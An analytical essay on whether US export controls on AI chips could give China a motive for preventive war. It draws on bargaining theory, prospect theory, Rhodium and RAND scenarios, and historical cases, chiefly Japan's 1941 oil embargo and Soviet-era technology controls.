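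The participants were making choices about money, and their median age was 29. Averages also hide a lot of variation between people. Ruggeri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most people showed some of the theory's nine supposed irrationalities and nobody showed all nine. The average result would therefore be a poor guide to how one leader in Beijing would behave.

Politicians do not appear to be more disciplined decision-makers than the public. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to the usual errors as other citizens, and more inclined to persist with a failing course because of what they had already put into it.

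Advisers may also fail to restrain a reckless leader. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to take risks when facing losses. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups that decided as equals, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Real advisers have some advantages that the experiments left out, such as access to intelligence and, in some systems, the ability to refuse an order. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a committee will automatically correct this bias.

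Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Kertzer applied the findings to Vladimir Putin, telling the Harvard Gazette that Putin might be willing to push for riskier military action because the invasion was going worse than he had expected, and that group deliberation would probably not stop him. That September, after a Ukrainian offensive had driven Russian troops out of most of the Kharkiv region, Putin called up 300,000 reservists, declared four Ukrainian provinces part of Russia, and hinted at using nuclear weapons. He did not use nuclear weapons when his troops abandoned Kherson, the capital of one of those provinces, six weeks after the declaration.

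Putin's decision to call up reservists fits prospect theory and gambling for resurrection equally well, and a shortage of soldiers could also explain it. His restraint with nuclear weapons is more informative because it came at a moment of humiliation. He was willing to escalate when failure would leave him roughly where he was, but not when it could have left him much worse off. The inequality suggests that a leader who still has something to lose would behave this way.

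Most historical applications of prospect theory have the same ambiguity. Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) uses the theory to explain why President Jimmy Carter tried to rescue the American hostages in Tehran in April 1980. The mission was unlikely to succeed, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane in the desert. Carter was certainly in a losing position, but he was also behind in his campaign for re-election, so a purely selfish calculation could have led him to the same choice. He also chose a limited rescue over mining Iran's harbours or bombing the country, which would have been much more likely to start a war.

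### Cornered states that held back

Desperation does not reliably produce escalation. Several of the states that other countries have tried hardest to corner gave way or bargained instead. Pauly's case studies include Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, suspected throughout his negotiations with Washington and London that they meant to disarm him and then attack him. The invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam in 2003 made him more afraid. He responded by asking for assurances rather than lashing out, and he gave up his nuclear programme that December. Eight years later, as he had feared, American and British aircraft helped to topple him.

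South Africa built its bombs while under sanctions and dismantled them as white rule was ending. Pauly attributes the dismantling mainly to racism, since the government did not want a Black-majority successor to inherit the weapons. Whatever the motive, a regime about to lose power had nuclear weapons and did not use them to attack or to bargain for its survival.

These cases offer limited reassurance. Pauly chose them to study bargaining over nuclear programmes, so they don't show how often desperate states fight. Libya and Iraq were also so much weaker than the United States that their chance of winning a gamble was close to zero, and at those odds the inequality predicts restraint even from a desperate leader. Saddam may not have been desperate, since he had lived with sanctions for years and seems to have expected to outlast them. China has far better options than any of these states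 had. Japan, which went to war in 1941 under an oil embargo, is the usual example of a cornered state that did attack.

The Soviet Union is a better comparison in terms of strength. It had sent tanks into East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep its allies in line. Specialists who saw a crisis coming in the 1980s usually assumed that it would use force again. In 1989 it let the governments of Eastern Europe fall, and two years later it ceased to exist while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Some senior officials did gamble in August 1991, when they put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

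The plotters gambled on a move against rivals at home, which had some chance of saving the union, whereas an attack on the West had none. Gorbachev lost his office and his country that December, but he kept his life and his freedom.

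## Why a state that expects to fall behind may act early

Some leaders have gone to war from a comfortable position because they expected to lose that position, unlike a desperate leader, who gambles because his position is already bad. In early summer 1914, Germany had the most formidable army in Europe and a fast-growing economy. Yet according to the foreign minister's later account, the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

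Moltke was proposing a preventive war, meant to avoid a worse position later, rather than a pre-emptive war, which forestalls an attack that seems imminent. A state in decline loses something with every year it waits, unlike a desperate leader whose odds stay the same. A rival can also calm a desperate leader by improving that leader's position now, but Moltke wanted Germany to be secure in 1917, and nobody could guarantee that in 1914.

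China is rich and well armed, so it has a lot to lose. Its leaders could still have a reason to take risks in 2027 if they feared that AI restrictions would leave China at America's mercy in 2030.

### A promise the stronger side would break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that they misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to bluff about their own. Another is the commitment problem. Even when both sides have full information, a state may be unable to trust its rival to keep a bargain once the rival has grown stronger.

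In a simple example, two states, A and B, bargain over something worth 100 now and will bargain over another 100 in five years. If they fight, the winner takes everything still to come, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. A has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance in five years. Both sides know these numbers.

Fighting now is worth 150 to A (80% of 200, minus 10) and 30 to B. War would therefore waste 20 of the 200, and both would be better off with a deal that gave A 160 and B 40.

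In five years, a war would be worth only 10 to A and 70 to B. B would not accept less than 70 of the second 100, so A could get at most 30. Even if B gave A the entire first 100, A would end up with at most 130. Fighting now is worth 150 to A, so A attacks.

B would promise A 60 in the second round, since B would still be better off than if it fought a war now. But when the second round came, B could break the promise and keep at least 70 instead of 40. A knows this, so it has no reason to rely on the promise.

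If A's chance of winning falls only from 80% to 70%, a war in five years would still be worth 60 to A, so B would have to leave A at least that much. B can then keep the peace by offering slightly more than 90 today, and is better off doing so. With these numbers, B can always keep the peace if A's chance stays above 60%, and never can if it falls below 40%.

Robert Powell generalised the result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one bargain and the next by more than the rising side can compensate for in the meantime. To cause this, the shift has to be both large and fast, because the rising side can compensate its rival for a slow shift as it happens.

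In the case of AI, Beijing might fear that Washington will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against the Chinese Communist Party. Washington could promise not to, but no one could hold it to that promise once it had such a lead. In principle, an outside body with the power to enforce the promise would solve the problem. But *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to very rapid AI progress, warns that leaders may be very reluctant to give up sovereignty, even when coordination requires it.

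One reason the example fits China poorly is that A starts out strong. If A's chance of winning were 20% now and 5% later, a war now would be worth only 30 to it, and B could easily offer it more than that. Preventive war mainly tempts strong states that are in decline. Dale Copeland similarly argues from history in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the states that start major wars are usually dominant military powers that fear a deep decline. By that argument, the United States may be the more likely of the two AI rivals to start a war.

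The other is that A's decline in the example simply happens. Nobody in Berlin could stop Russia's population from growing, but governments decide who gets chips. Washington could shrink the shift that Beijing fears by selling it more chips, but holds back because it fears a shift in the other direction.

### Trade that may not last

In his later book, *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that trade can either discourage war or encourage it, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue. Liberals have long argued that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists reply that a country that depends on imports is vulnerable and may fight to secure them. In 1913 Germany traded heavily with Britain, France and Russia, and a year later it was at war with all three. Copeland attributes this partly to German fears of losing access to markets and raw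 materials.

Suppose a country gains 20 a year from imported chips but would lose 30 a year if the supply stopped, because it has built its industry around them. If its leaders think there is a 90% chance that the supply will last, the trade is worth 0.9 × 20 minus 0.1 × 30, or 15. If they think the chance is 50%, the trade is worth −5, even though the same number of chips is arriving.

So permission to buy H200 chips may do little to reassure Beijing if it expects Washington to reverse the decision. This also complicates a popular American argument against tight controls. Rhodium Group describes a camp of "tech doves" who want to keep selling to China in the hope that Chinese dependence will give Washington leverage. But that leverage is the ability to threaten a cut-off, and a buyer that hears such threats will expect one. Copeland worried most about states that depend on a supplier who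 keeps the option of stopping.

Beijing's drive for self-reliance would lower China's loss from a cut-off. If that loss fell from 30 to 5, the trade would still be worth having at even odds. In Copeland's terms, self-reliance might eventually make the rivalry less dangerous, though China remains exposed until its own chips are good enough. Supporters of controls, however, tend to treat Chinese self-reliance as the main way the policy could fail.

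A weakness of the theory is that a government already planning a war has good reason to expect an embargo, so pessimism about trade can be a result of aggressive plans as well as a cause. Historians can sometimes work out from the archives which came first, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can do that for China today.

### Restrictions as a substitute for war

Although restrictions can be dangerous, they may also remove one reason for war. Most research on sanctions examines whether they win concessions, and often finds that they do not. In *Sanctions and Preventive War* (2017), Daniel McCormack and Henry Pascoe argue that sanctions can work without any concession, by slowing a rising target's growth. The sender then has less reason to attack before the target becomes too strong.

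The earlier example can show this if A imposes sanctions on B. Suppose the sanctions reduce A's payoff by 5 but keep its future chance of winning at 70% instead of letting it fall to 20%. B can then avoid war by offering A a little over 95 in the first round. B keeps nearly 45 in total, less whatever damage the sanctions do. That is bad for B, but probably better than a war, from which it could expect only 30.

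The chip controls of October 2022 fit the pattern of a state that acts early for fear of falling behind well, since Washington attached no demand to them and wanted to slow China down. Lifting the controls would not necessarily make the world safer, because an American government that watched China catch up quickly in AI might consider much worse measures than a licensing rule.

The controls give China the motive for preventive war if they turn its rise into a decline, but not if they only slow it. Suppose Beijing thinks it would have a 40% chance of prevailing in a confrontation today and, without controls, a 60% chance in five years. If controls cut the later figure to 50%, Beijing would resent them but still be better off waiting. If they cut it to 25%, Beijing would have a reason to act now. Beijing would resent any drop from 60%, more so the larger the drop, but its reason to act early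 depends on how far its future chances fall below today's 40%.

Even at 25%, war is not inevitable. Under the same assumptions, a war now would be worth 70 to Beijing, and Washington could keep the peace by conceding a little over half of what is at stake in the first round. But the chip controls are a policy of denial and include no such concession, so Washington would have to make one elsewhere, perhaps over trade or security.

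### Two paths for the compute gap

Rhodium Group published scenarios in December 2026 that help show whether China would be rising or falling. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute. On the transactional path, Washington channels Chinese demand for rented compute through the big American cloud companies. On the strict path, it enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 chips. Each path has one version in which China struggles to expand its own chip production and another in which it succeeds.

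| US policy | Growth in Chinese chip output | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 times | 3 times |
| Strict | Weak | 12 times | 17 times |
| Strict | Strong | 12 times | 5 times |

In both transactional cases, China gains on the United States after 2027, so it has reason to be patient. Under strict controls with weak chip output, it keeps falling behind, and the preventive motive would shift to Beijing. Under strict controls with strong output, the incentive is less clear because the American lead doubles from 6 times to 12 before shrinking to 5. A government that foresaw this would want to wait for the lead to shrink, but in 2027 it would not know whether chip output would turn out strong or weak.

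Under strict controls, the danger depends heavily on Chinese chip production. Two other forecasts support the weak version. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei plans to put more compute into each chip and link far more chips together, but Somala and Bye think export controls limit its most important ways of growing and that it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. These gaps are much wider than Rhodium's because these forecasts cover only what each side makes, and Chinese firms get much of their compute by buying, renting or smuggling it.

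Beijing will act on its own forecast, though, and it knows more about its factories than outsiders do. It may also give less weight to the compute it rents, because on the transactional path some of the computing power that narrows the gap would sit in data centres run by American companies, and Washington could cut it off in a crisis. Without that compute, a lead of 3 to 1 would be wider.

A lead in compute also does not by itself give a state a better chance of winning a war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat AI models as decisive while overlooking manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, minerals and logistics. China is strong in several of these. If its leaders expect the country to gain ground overall, they may not see it as a declining power even if it falls behind in compute. A preventive motive therefore requires a reason to expect that AI will soon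 outweigh the other factors.

### Why some people think the window is short

The leading candidate is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describes a spectrum that runs from what AI companies have done for years, using their models to write code and tune chips, to "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. Rhodium judges that the full form is not yet possible but may be getting close.

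Timing depends on what would happen to a small lead. Suppose one country's AI is 20% better than another's. If both improve by the same percentage each year, the lead stays at 20%. But if AI does the research, the better AI will also improve faster. Suppose the leader's AI starts out improving by 60% a year and the follower's by 50%, and each rate rises in proportion to how good the AI has become. After eighteen months, the leader's AI would be ten times as good as when it started, and the follower's four times as good. The lead would have grown from 20% to 200%.

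These numbers are invented, and they leave out everything that might slow the process, such as chip shortages or experiments that take months to run. But they illustrate why the belief matters so much in Fearon and Powell's framework. The two sides can keep renegotiating if power shifts over twenty years, but they may get only one chance to strike a bargain beforehand if most of the shift happens in eighteen months.

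According to CSIS, some American strategists believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, will found a "hundred-year dynasty". On this view, export controls are one half of a strategy, and expanding American compute as fast as possible is the other.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tight export controls for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow how fast AI becomes more capable so that work on its risks can keep up. But he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so he thinks the United States can slow down only if China does not overtake it. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking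 equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants Washington to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

The plan is coherent if AI is both dangerous and decisive. A country with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Amodei's company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but that does not make the argument wrong.

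The two halves of the plan would have opposite effects on a rival worried about decline. Slower American progress would make the shift in power smaller and more gradual, which should calm Beijing, but tighter controls would make the shift larger. The controls already affect Beijing, while a later American government could abandon the slowdown. Legal limits on the pace of development would be harder to drop than a company's voluntary pledge, but Congress could still repeal them.

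Bauschard questions the premise of Amodei's plan. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how that lead would produce military domination. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, has played down recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. Rhodium places him among those who think tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance. Wessner argues that controls delay China, but that if no decisive moment arrives during the delay, the United States will have lost sales and encouraged a competitor for little lasting gain.

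Much of this disagreement is about timing. ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI has important effects in the short run. People who expect full recursive self-improvement within a year or two therefore have the strongest reason to favour strict controls. If Beijing came to share their forecast, it would also have the strongest reason to fear those controls. If it shared Huang's view instead, it would see them as a damaging delay in making its own chips, and would have no reason to rush into anything risky.

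### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND. They consider three scenarios in which a race to AGI might lead to preventive war, and judge the probability low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which are listed in the newsletter Import AI.

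The odds of an attack depend first on how much leaders expect the balance of power to shift. The odds are higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Export controls can directly increase the expected shift by making that lead larger and longer-lasting. But leaders who expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, would see no sudden shift to prevent.

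The second variable is how well preventive action would work. An attack on data centres might delay a rival by months or years, and the rival could rebuild. If the rival had also copied its best models to other sites, the attacker might have started a war for a short delay. Strategists outside government have proposed and debated sabotage of this kind, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but a state would have reason to try it only if the state thought the delay would be long enough to change the outcome.

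The third factor is what China would risk by acting, and nuclear weapons matter most here. An attack on American soil could lead to a war that ended the Chinese state much faster than any chip shortage could. Safer measures are unlikely to be as effective. A covert cyberattack, for example, would carry less risk, partly because China might deny it, but it might also achieve less.

The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either through war or through excessive demands by the rival. A state can fall behind a neighbour it trusts and remain calm. Canada, for example, has not considered preventive war against the United States for a long time. To act early, China's leaders would have to believe both that they were losing ground and that Washington would exploit it. A restriction that Washington presented as a way to keep China down permanently would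 strengthen both beliefs, while one with a narrow and believable purpose might strengthen only the first.

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One reason may be that a state with a monopoly has better weapons and so would lose less by attacking, while the state behind must attack a stronger opponent. This fits Copeland's finding about dominant powers. It also helps McCormack and Pascoe's case, since controls that keep China well behind would give Washington less reason to defend its lead by force.

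The most serious objection to the claim that chip controls make war more likely is that, while they may make China somewhat more inclined to attack, they may make the United States somewhat less so. If the United States had the stronger motive to attack before the controls, the total risk of war could fall. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether it does.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of AI far more capable than people, and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Espionage might erase the leader's advantage before it mattered. Fearon, who gave the commitment problem its modern form, has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. If he is right,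 a nuclear-armed China could fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion, so its power would fall much less than its share of compute.

But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also raise a problem that the two-period example deliberately omits. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of its abilities are unreliable, so two rival governments could each conclude that they were likely to win.

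*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is gloomier. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first. It becomes more manageable when he includes dangers that both sides share, such as AI that escapes human control. These results follow from the payoffs he chose, so they show what would happen if governments saw the race that way, but not whether they do.

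Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand what powerful AI might do, but those who become convinced that it will transform the balance of power are also most likely to consider attacking a rival to stop it. Amodei, for example, wrote his essays to persuade Americans to slow down, but people in Beijing can read them too.

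## Japan in 1941 and other states under severe pressure

People who warn that economic pressure can start a war usually point to Japan. In 1940 Japan bought 76.7% of its imported petroleum from the United States and 14.6% from the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), as Okazaki and Okubo (2024) report in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*. By August 1941 both supplies had stopped. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, although several of its own experts expected it to lose.

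Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its need for raw materials was both a cause and a result of that war. Army officers who had studied Germany's defeat in 1918 concluded that Japan needed resources that nobody could blockade, which was one reason they seized Manchuria in 1931. Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japanese conquests provoked Western sanctions, which strengthened the Japanese who wanted more conquests.

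### How a freeze became an embargo

American restrictions began in July 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt limited exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. He extended the limits to all iron and steel scrap that autumn, and to copper and other metals over the winter. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could attack Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States.

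Under the freeze, a Japanese buyer could still purchase oil, but needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars. According to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), Roosevelt meant to let some oil through and to tighten the noose with "a jerk now and then". He feared that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies. But officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department thought Japan would back down, and they refused every application. Roosevelt learned of this in August, when he returned from a meeting with Winston Churchill, and left the embargo in place. Record suggests that he did not want to appear to retreat, or had come to think war was unavoidable.

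Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was the deliberate result of an American policy dating back to the years after the First World War, not an accident. The Japanese government could not tell whether it was deliberate. It knew only that the oil had stopped and that the country had lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

According to Record, Japan's oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months under normal use, and much less time if it fought a major campaign. In October Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour, or nearly 300,000 tons a month. So every month of negotiation used up fuel that Japan would need if the negotiations failed. A government that wanted to wait a year to see whether Germany defeated the Soviet Union might by then have been unable to fight.

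### From July to December

After the oil stopped, Japan's leaders tried diplomacy before choosing war. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that Nagano first advised the Emperor to drop the alliance with Germany and Italy and reach an agreement with Washington. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt, but Washington wanted the two governments to settle their main disagreements first. On 6 September a conference in the Emperor's presence agreed to keep talking, and to prepare for war if the talks showed no promise by early October.

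The main disagreement was over China, where the United States wanted Japanese troops to leave and the Japanese army refused. On 14 October Konoe urged the war minister, General Hideki Tojo, to give way for a time to avoid a war with America. Tojo would not, and Konoe resigned. Tojo succeeded him, with instructions from the Emperor to disregard the September decision and reconsider everything. After more than two weeks of almost continuous meetings, his government reached much the same decision, with a new deadline at the end of November.

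Japan then made Washington two offers. Under the first, Japan would leave most of China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for about 25 years. Under the second, it would leave southern Indochina at once, and the United States would supply oil and stay out of Japan's dealings with China. The Americans rejected the first offer and considered answering the second with a temporary deal, which the US army and navy wanted because they needed time to prepare. But China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Roosevelt dropped the idea. On 26 November, the day the Americans delivered their reply, the Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii.

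Four days later, Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo replied that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". The government decided on war the next day.

Konoe had described the option of holding back, and Tojo had explained why he saw little value in it. Earlier in November, Tojo had warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years, which would have meant losing rank rather than ceasing to exist. But Yoshimichi Hara, the president of the Emperor's advisory council, said that the country's existence was at stake, and he included its gains from wars since 1894 among the things it stood to lose. These men had come to see the empire as part of the country. An outsider who asked only whether Japan or its government would survive peace on American terms would have badly underestimated how far they would go.

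### What Tokyo's forecasters told it

In the summer of 1941, Japan's new Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the United States, using some of the country's most promising mid-ranking officers and its best data. *Desperate Measures* (2020), a study of economic isolation in wartime, reports that the institute told the cabinet the war was unwinnable, and that Tojo listened closely. Morton reports that the institute's studies also proposed invading the Dutch East Indies in November and launching surprise attacks on British and American territory a month later. Both accounts can be true, since the institute could have planned the opening attacks even though it expected Japan to lose.

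A better-known story comes from Hiromi Arisawa, an economist in the Akimaru group, which the army hired to study the economies of the major powers. He later recalled that the group had reported Britain and America to be twenty times as strong as Japan, and that the army had burned the report because it disliked the conclusion.

The surviving reports do not support this account. In 2014 the historian Kuniaki Makino found the second volume of the group's study of Britain and America for sale on a second-hand book website. Makino (2015) points out in *On Report on Allied Economic Capacity for War* that neither volume discusses Japan's economy or contains the ratio of 20 to 1. Army publications from 1942 refer to the study as already in circulation, so the army had not burned it.

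The army wanted the group to find weaknesses it could attack, but the economists found hardly any in the combined American and British economies except in shipping. Britain depended on the United States for $5.75 billion of finished war supplies, which had to cross the Atlantic in British ships. The report estimated that the two countries could build at most 2.5 million tons of shipping in 1941 and 4 million in 1942. If Germany and Italy sank more than that, Britain's fleet would fall below the 11 million tons it needed, and its war effort would soon fail. The report therefore suggested wearing Britain down by sinking ships and seizing colonies.

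Makino thinks a careful reader could still have seen that the war was reckless. But readers who wanted a war could also use the report to imagine winning it. Its recommendations closely resemble the plan for ending the war that Japan's leaders approved on 15 November. Under that plan, Japan would take South-East Asia and fortify a ring of islands, Germany would deal with Britain, and the Americans would tire of fighting and negotiate. The plan failed at almost every point. American shipyards alone built more than 4 million tons of shipping in 1942, and the attack on Pearl Harbor ended any American interest in a compromise.

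Even the oil proved hard to ship home. Okazaki and Okubo describe a naval officer who warned before the war that getting oil in the Indies and getting it home were completely different problems. His colleagues did not accept this. Japan captured the oil fields, but it lost more than 200,000 tons of tankers in the first three months of 1944.

### How cornered was Japan?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by HistoryNet, argues that Japan's decision to go to war with the United States "appears to have been rational". Japan's leaders weighed economic ruin, surrender to American demands and a war they would probably lose, and chose war as the option they disliked least. "Rational" here means only that the choice fitted their goals, and Sagan assumes that giving up China was intolerable. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, doubts that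 rational calculation can explain the choice and instead uses prospect theory, treating the army as the decision-maker.

Copeland's theory of trade expectations also fits. Japan depended on a supplier that had been tightening its restrictions for more than a year, and Japanese leaders had little reason to expect the supply to last. The theory explains why they wanted their own oil fields, but it explains less well why they expected a war with the United States to secure them.

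In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about his book *The Economic Weapon*, the historian Nicholas Mulder traces part of the story back to November 1935, when the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. The sanctions were too slow to save Ethiopia, but Germany and Japan studied them closely. Within weeks German defence planners were discussing how to make the country immune to a cut-off of raw materials, and the following year Hitler's government adopted a four-year plan to prepare for war. Germany and Japan both built plants to turn coal into fuel. Neither had enough resources at home, so the search for self-sufficiency led to conquest. Mulder says their leaders suffered from "temporal claustrophobia", a feeling that their chances would only get worse.

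Mulder does not think sanctions explain everything. He thinks war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable at some point, but that Japan's choice of sides was much more open. He also notes that Japan might have secured most of the oil it needed by treaty with the Dutch East Indies, but asked for too much. Because the United States was rearming, it would have had less to sell to Japan even without an embargo.

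*Desperate Measures* finds that isolation pushed Germany's leaders towards riskier strategies in both world wars, first because they feared losing public support and later because they were short of resources. The study is about states already at war, which describes Japan in 1941 but not China today.

The main objection is that Japan brought the pressure on itself. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's history *Japan 1941*, reports her evidence that many Japanese leaders warned that occupying southern Indochina would provoke the United States, but their government went ahead. Japan could also have ended the embargo by leaving China, which would have been humiliating but would have left it independent and at peace. Record blames both sides for miscalculating but still calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war.

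Domestic politics had also removed many of the people who might have chosen peace. *Planning for War* (2020), an essay on Japan's elite staff officers, argues that they knew American manufacturing output was nine times Japan's and went to war anyway. It attributes their decision to ambition, resentment of the Western powers and faith in Japanese courage. The finance minister, Korekiyo Takahashi, had said repeatedly that Japan would lose such a war, and young officers murdered him in 1936.

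Japan probably already wanted to rule East Asia before the embargo, but the embargo gave it a deadline. Without the embargo, Japan might still have attacked eventually, but it might have waited long enough to see the German advance stall outside Moscow, which happened the same week as Pearl Harbor.

### Oil in 1941 and chips today

Mulder points out that the chip controls involve nearly the same countries as the oil embargo, with the roles of Japan and China reversed. The two cases have other similarities, but also large differences.

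| | Oil embargo, 1941 | Chip controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few states acting together | A few states acting together |
| Scope | Most of Japan's foreign trade | Advanced chips and the tools to make them |
| Effect of waiting | Stocks run out in about two years | Existing chips keep working, but the rival pulls ahead |
| Production at home | Very little | Substantial and growing |
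| Terms for lifting it | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | None |
| Target's situation | At war since 1937 | At peace |
| Nuclear weapons | None on either side | Both sides |

The speed of the harm mainly affects when leaders must decide. Suppose a country's oil imports stop when it has enough oil for 24 months. After two years, its ships and aircraft cannot move. Suppose another country loses access to foreign chips, makes none of its own, and a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year. After two years, it still has 81% of its original computing power. It has lost ground mainly relative to a rival that keeps adding chips, so its leaders can wait, watch how much AI matters, and change their minds. They would face a deadline like Japan's only if they believed the gap was about to become permanent.

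Tojo's government could imagine a limited war that ended in a negotiated peace, but neither China's leaders nor an American president could count on a war staying limited, because both sides have nuclear weapons.

Japan could also capture the oil it lacked. The Dutch oil fields in the East Indies were within reach, and captured wells can produce again once engineers repair them. Taiwan's chip factories are the nearest modern equivalent, but they need a steady supply of foreign parts, materials and expertise.

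The narrower restrictions of 1940 resemble the chip controls more closely than the embargo does, because they covered strategic goods and left most trade alone. Japan did not respond to them by attacking the United States. According to Okazaki and Okubo, the ban on scrap metal strengthened the hardliners in the army and navy. They also cite the historian Akio Watanabe, who argued that measures halfway between inaction and full sanctions made American intentions hard to read and encouraged Japanese hawks to believe they could cope in the short run and take what they needed later. In the modern parallel, China would grow more hostile and more determined to supply itself, which would be harmful but not yet war.

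### Pressure without an attack

Britain and the United States also restricted Spain's oil supply, starting in the summer of 1940. Mulder says this worked so well that it made Washington overconfident about Japan. The Allies wanted Francisco Franco to stay out of the war. He could agree without giving up territory or admitting he had given in, whereas Japan would have had to abandon a war in which many Japanese had already died.

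The Soviet Union faced technology controls for more than forty years. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to deny the Soviet bloc goods with military uses. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with the chip controls, describes how Moscow evaded it through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries. In one case a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

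Moscow took many risks during those decades, in Berlin, Cuba and Afghanistan, but the embargo does not explain them. Washington often pressed for tighter controls in response to conflict, as it did after the Korean War broke out and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union is also the closest match to China, because it was a nuclear power that was long denied technology with no simple demand attached.

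The Soviet Union may have shown restraint partly because the controls leaked. In 1978 the Pentagon official who had run the American effort credited controls on electronics with a lead of only two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA found that Soviet forces were catching up in their use of integrated circuits faster than expected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the remaining gap more to the Soviet economy than to CoCom, because Soviet industry made poor use of the technology it obtained. China is better at absorbing foreign technology, which should make it less desperate. But the Soviet precedent would be less reassuring if Washington closed the gaps in its chip controls and AI turned out to be as decisive as some Americans expect.

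Libya responded differently to bombing and to sanctions. American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in April 1986, and in December 1988 Libyan agents destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992 and demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya carried out no comparable attack in response. It held out for seven years, then surrendered the suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended the sanctions. By the time Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, he had seen that compliance could bring relief.

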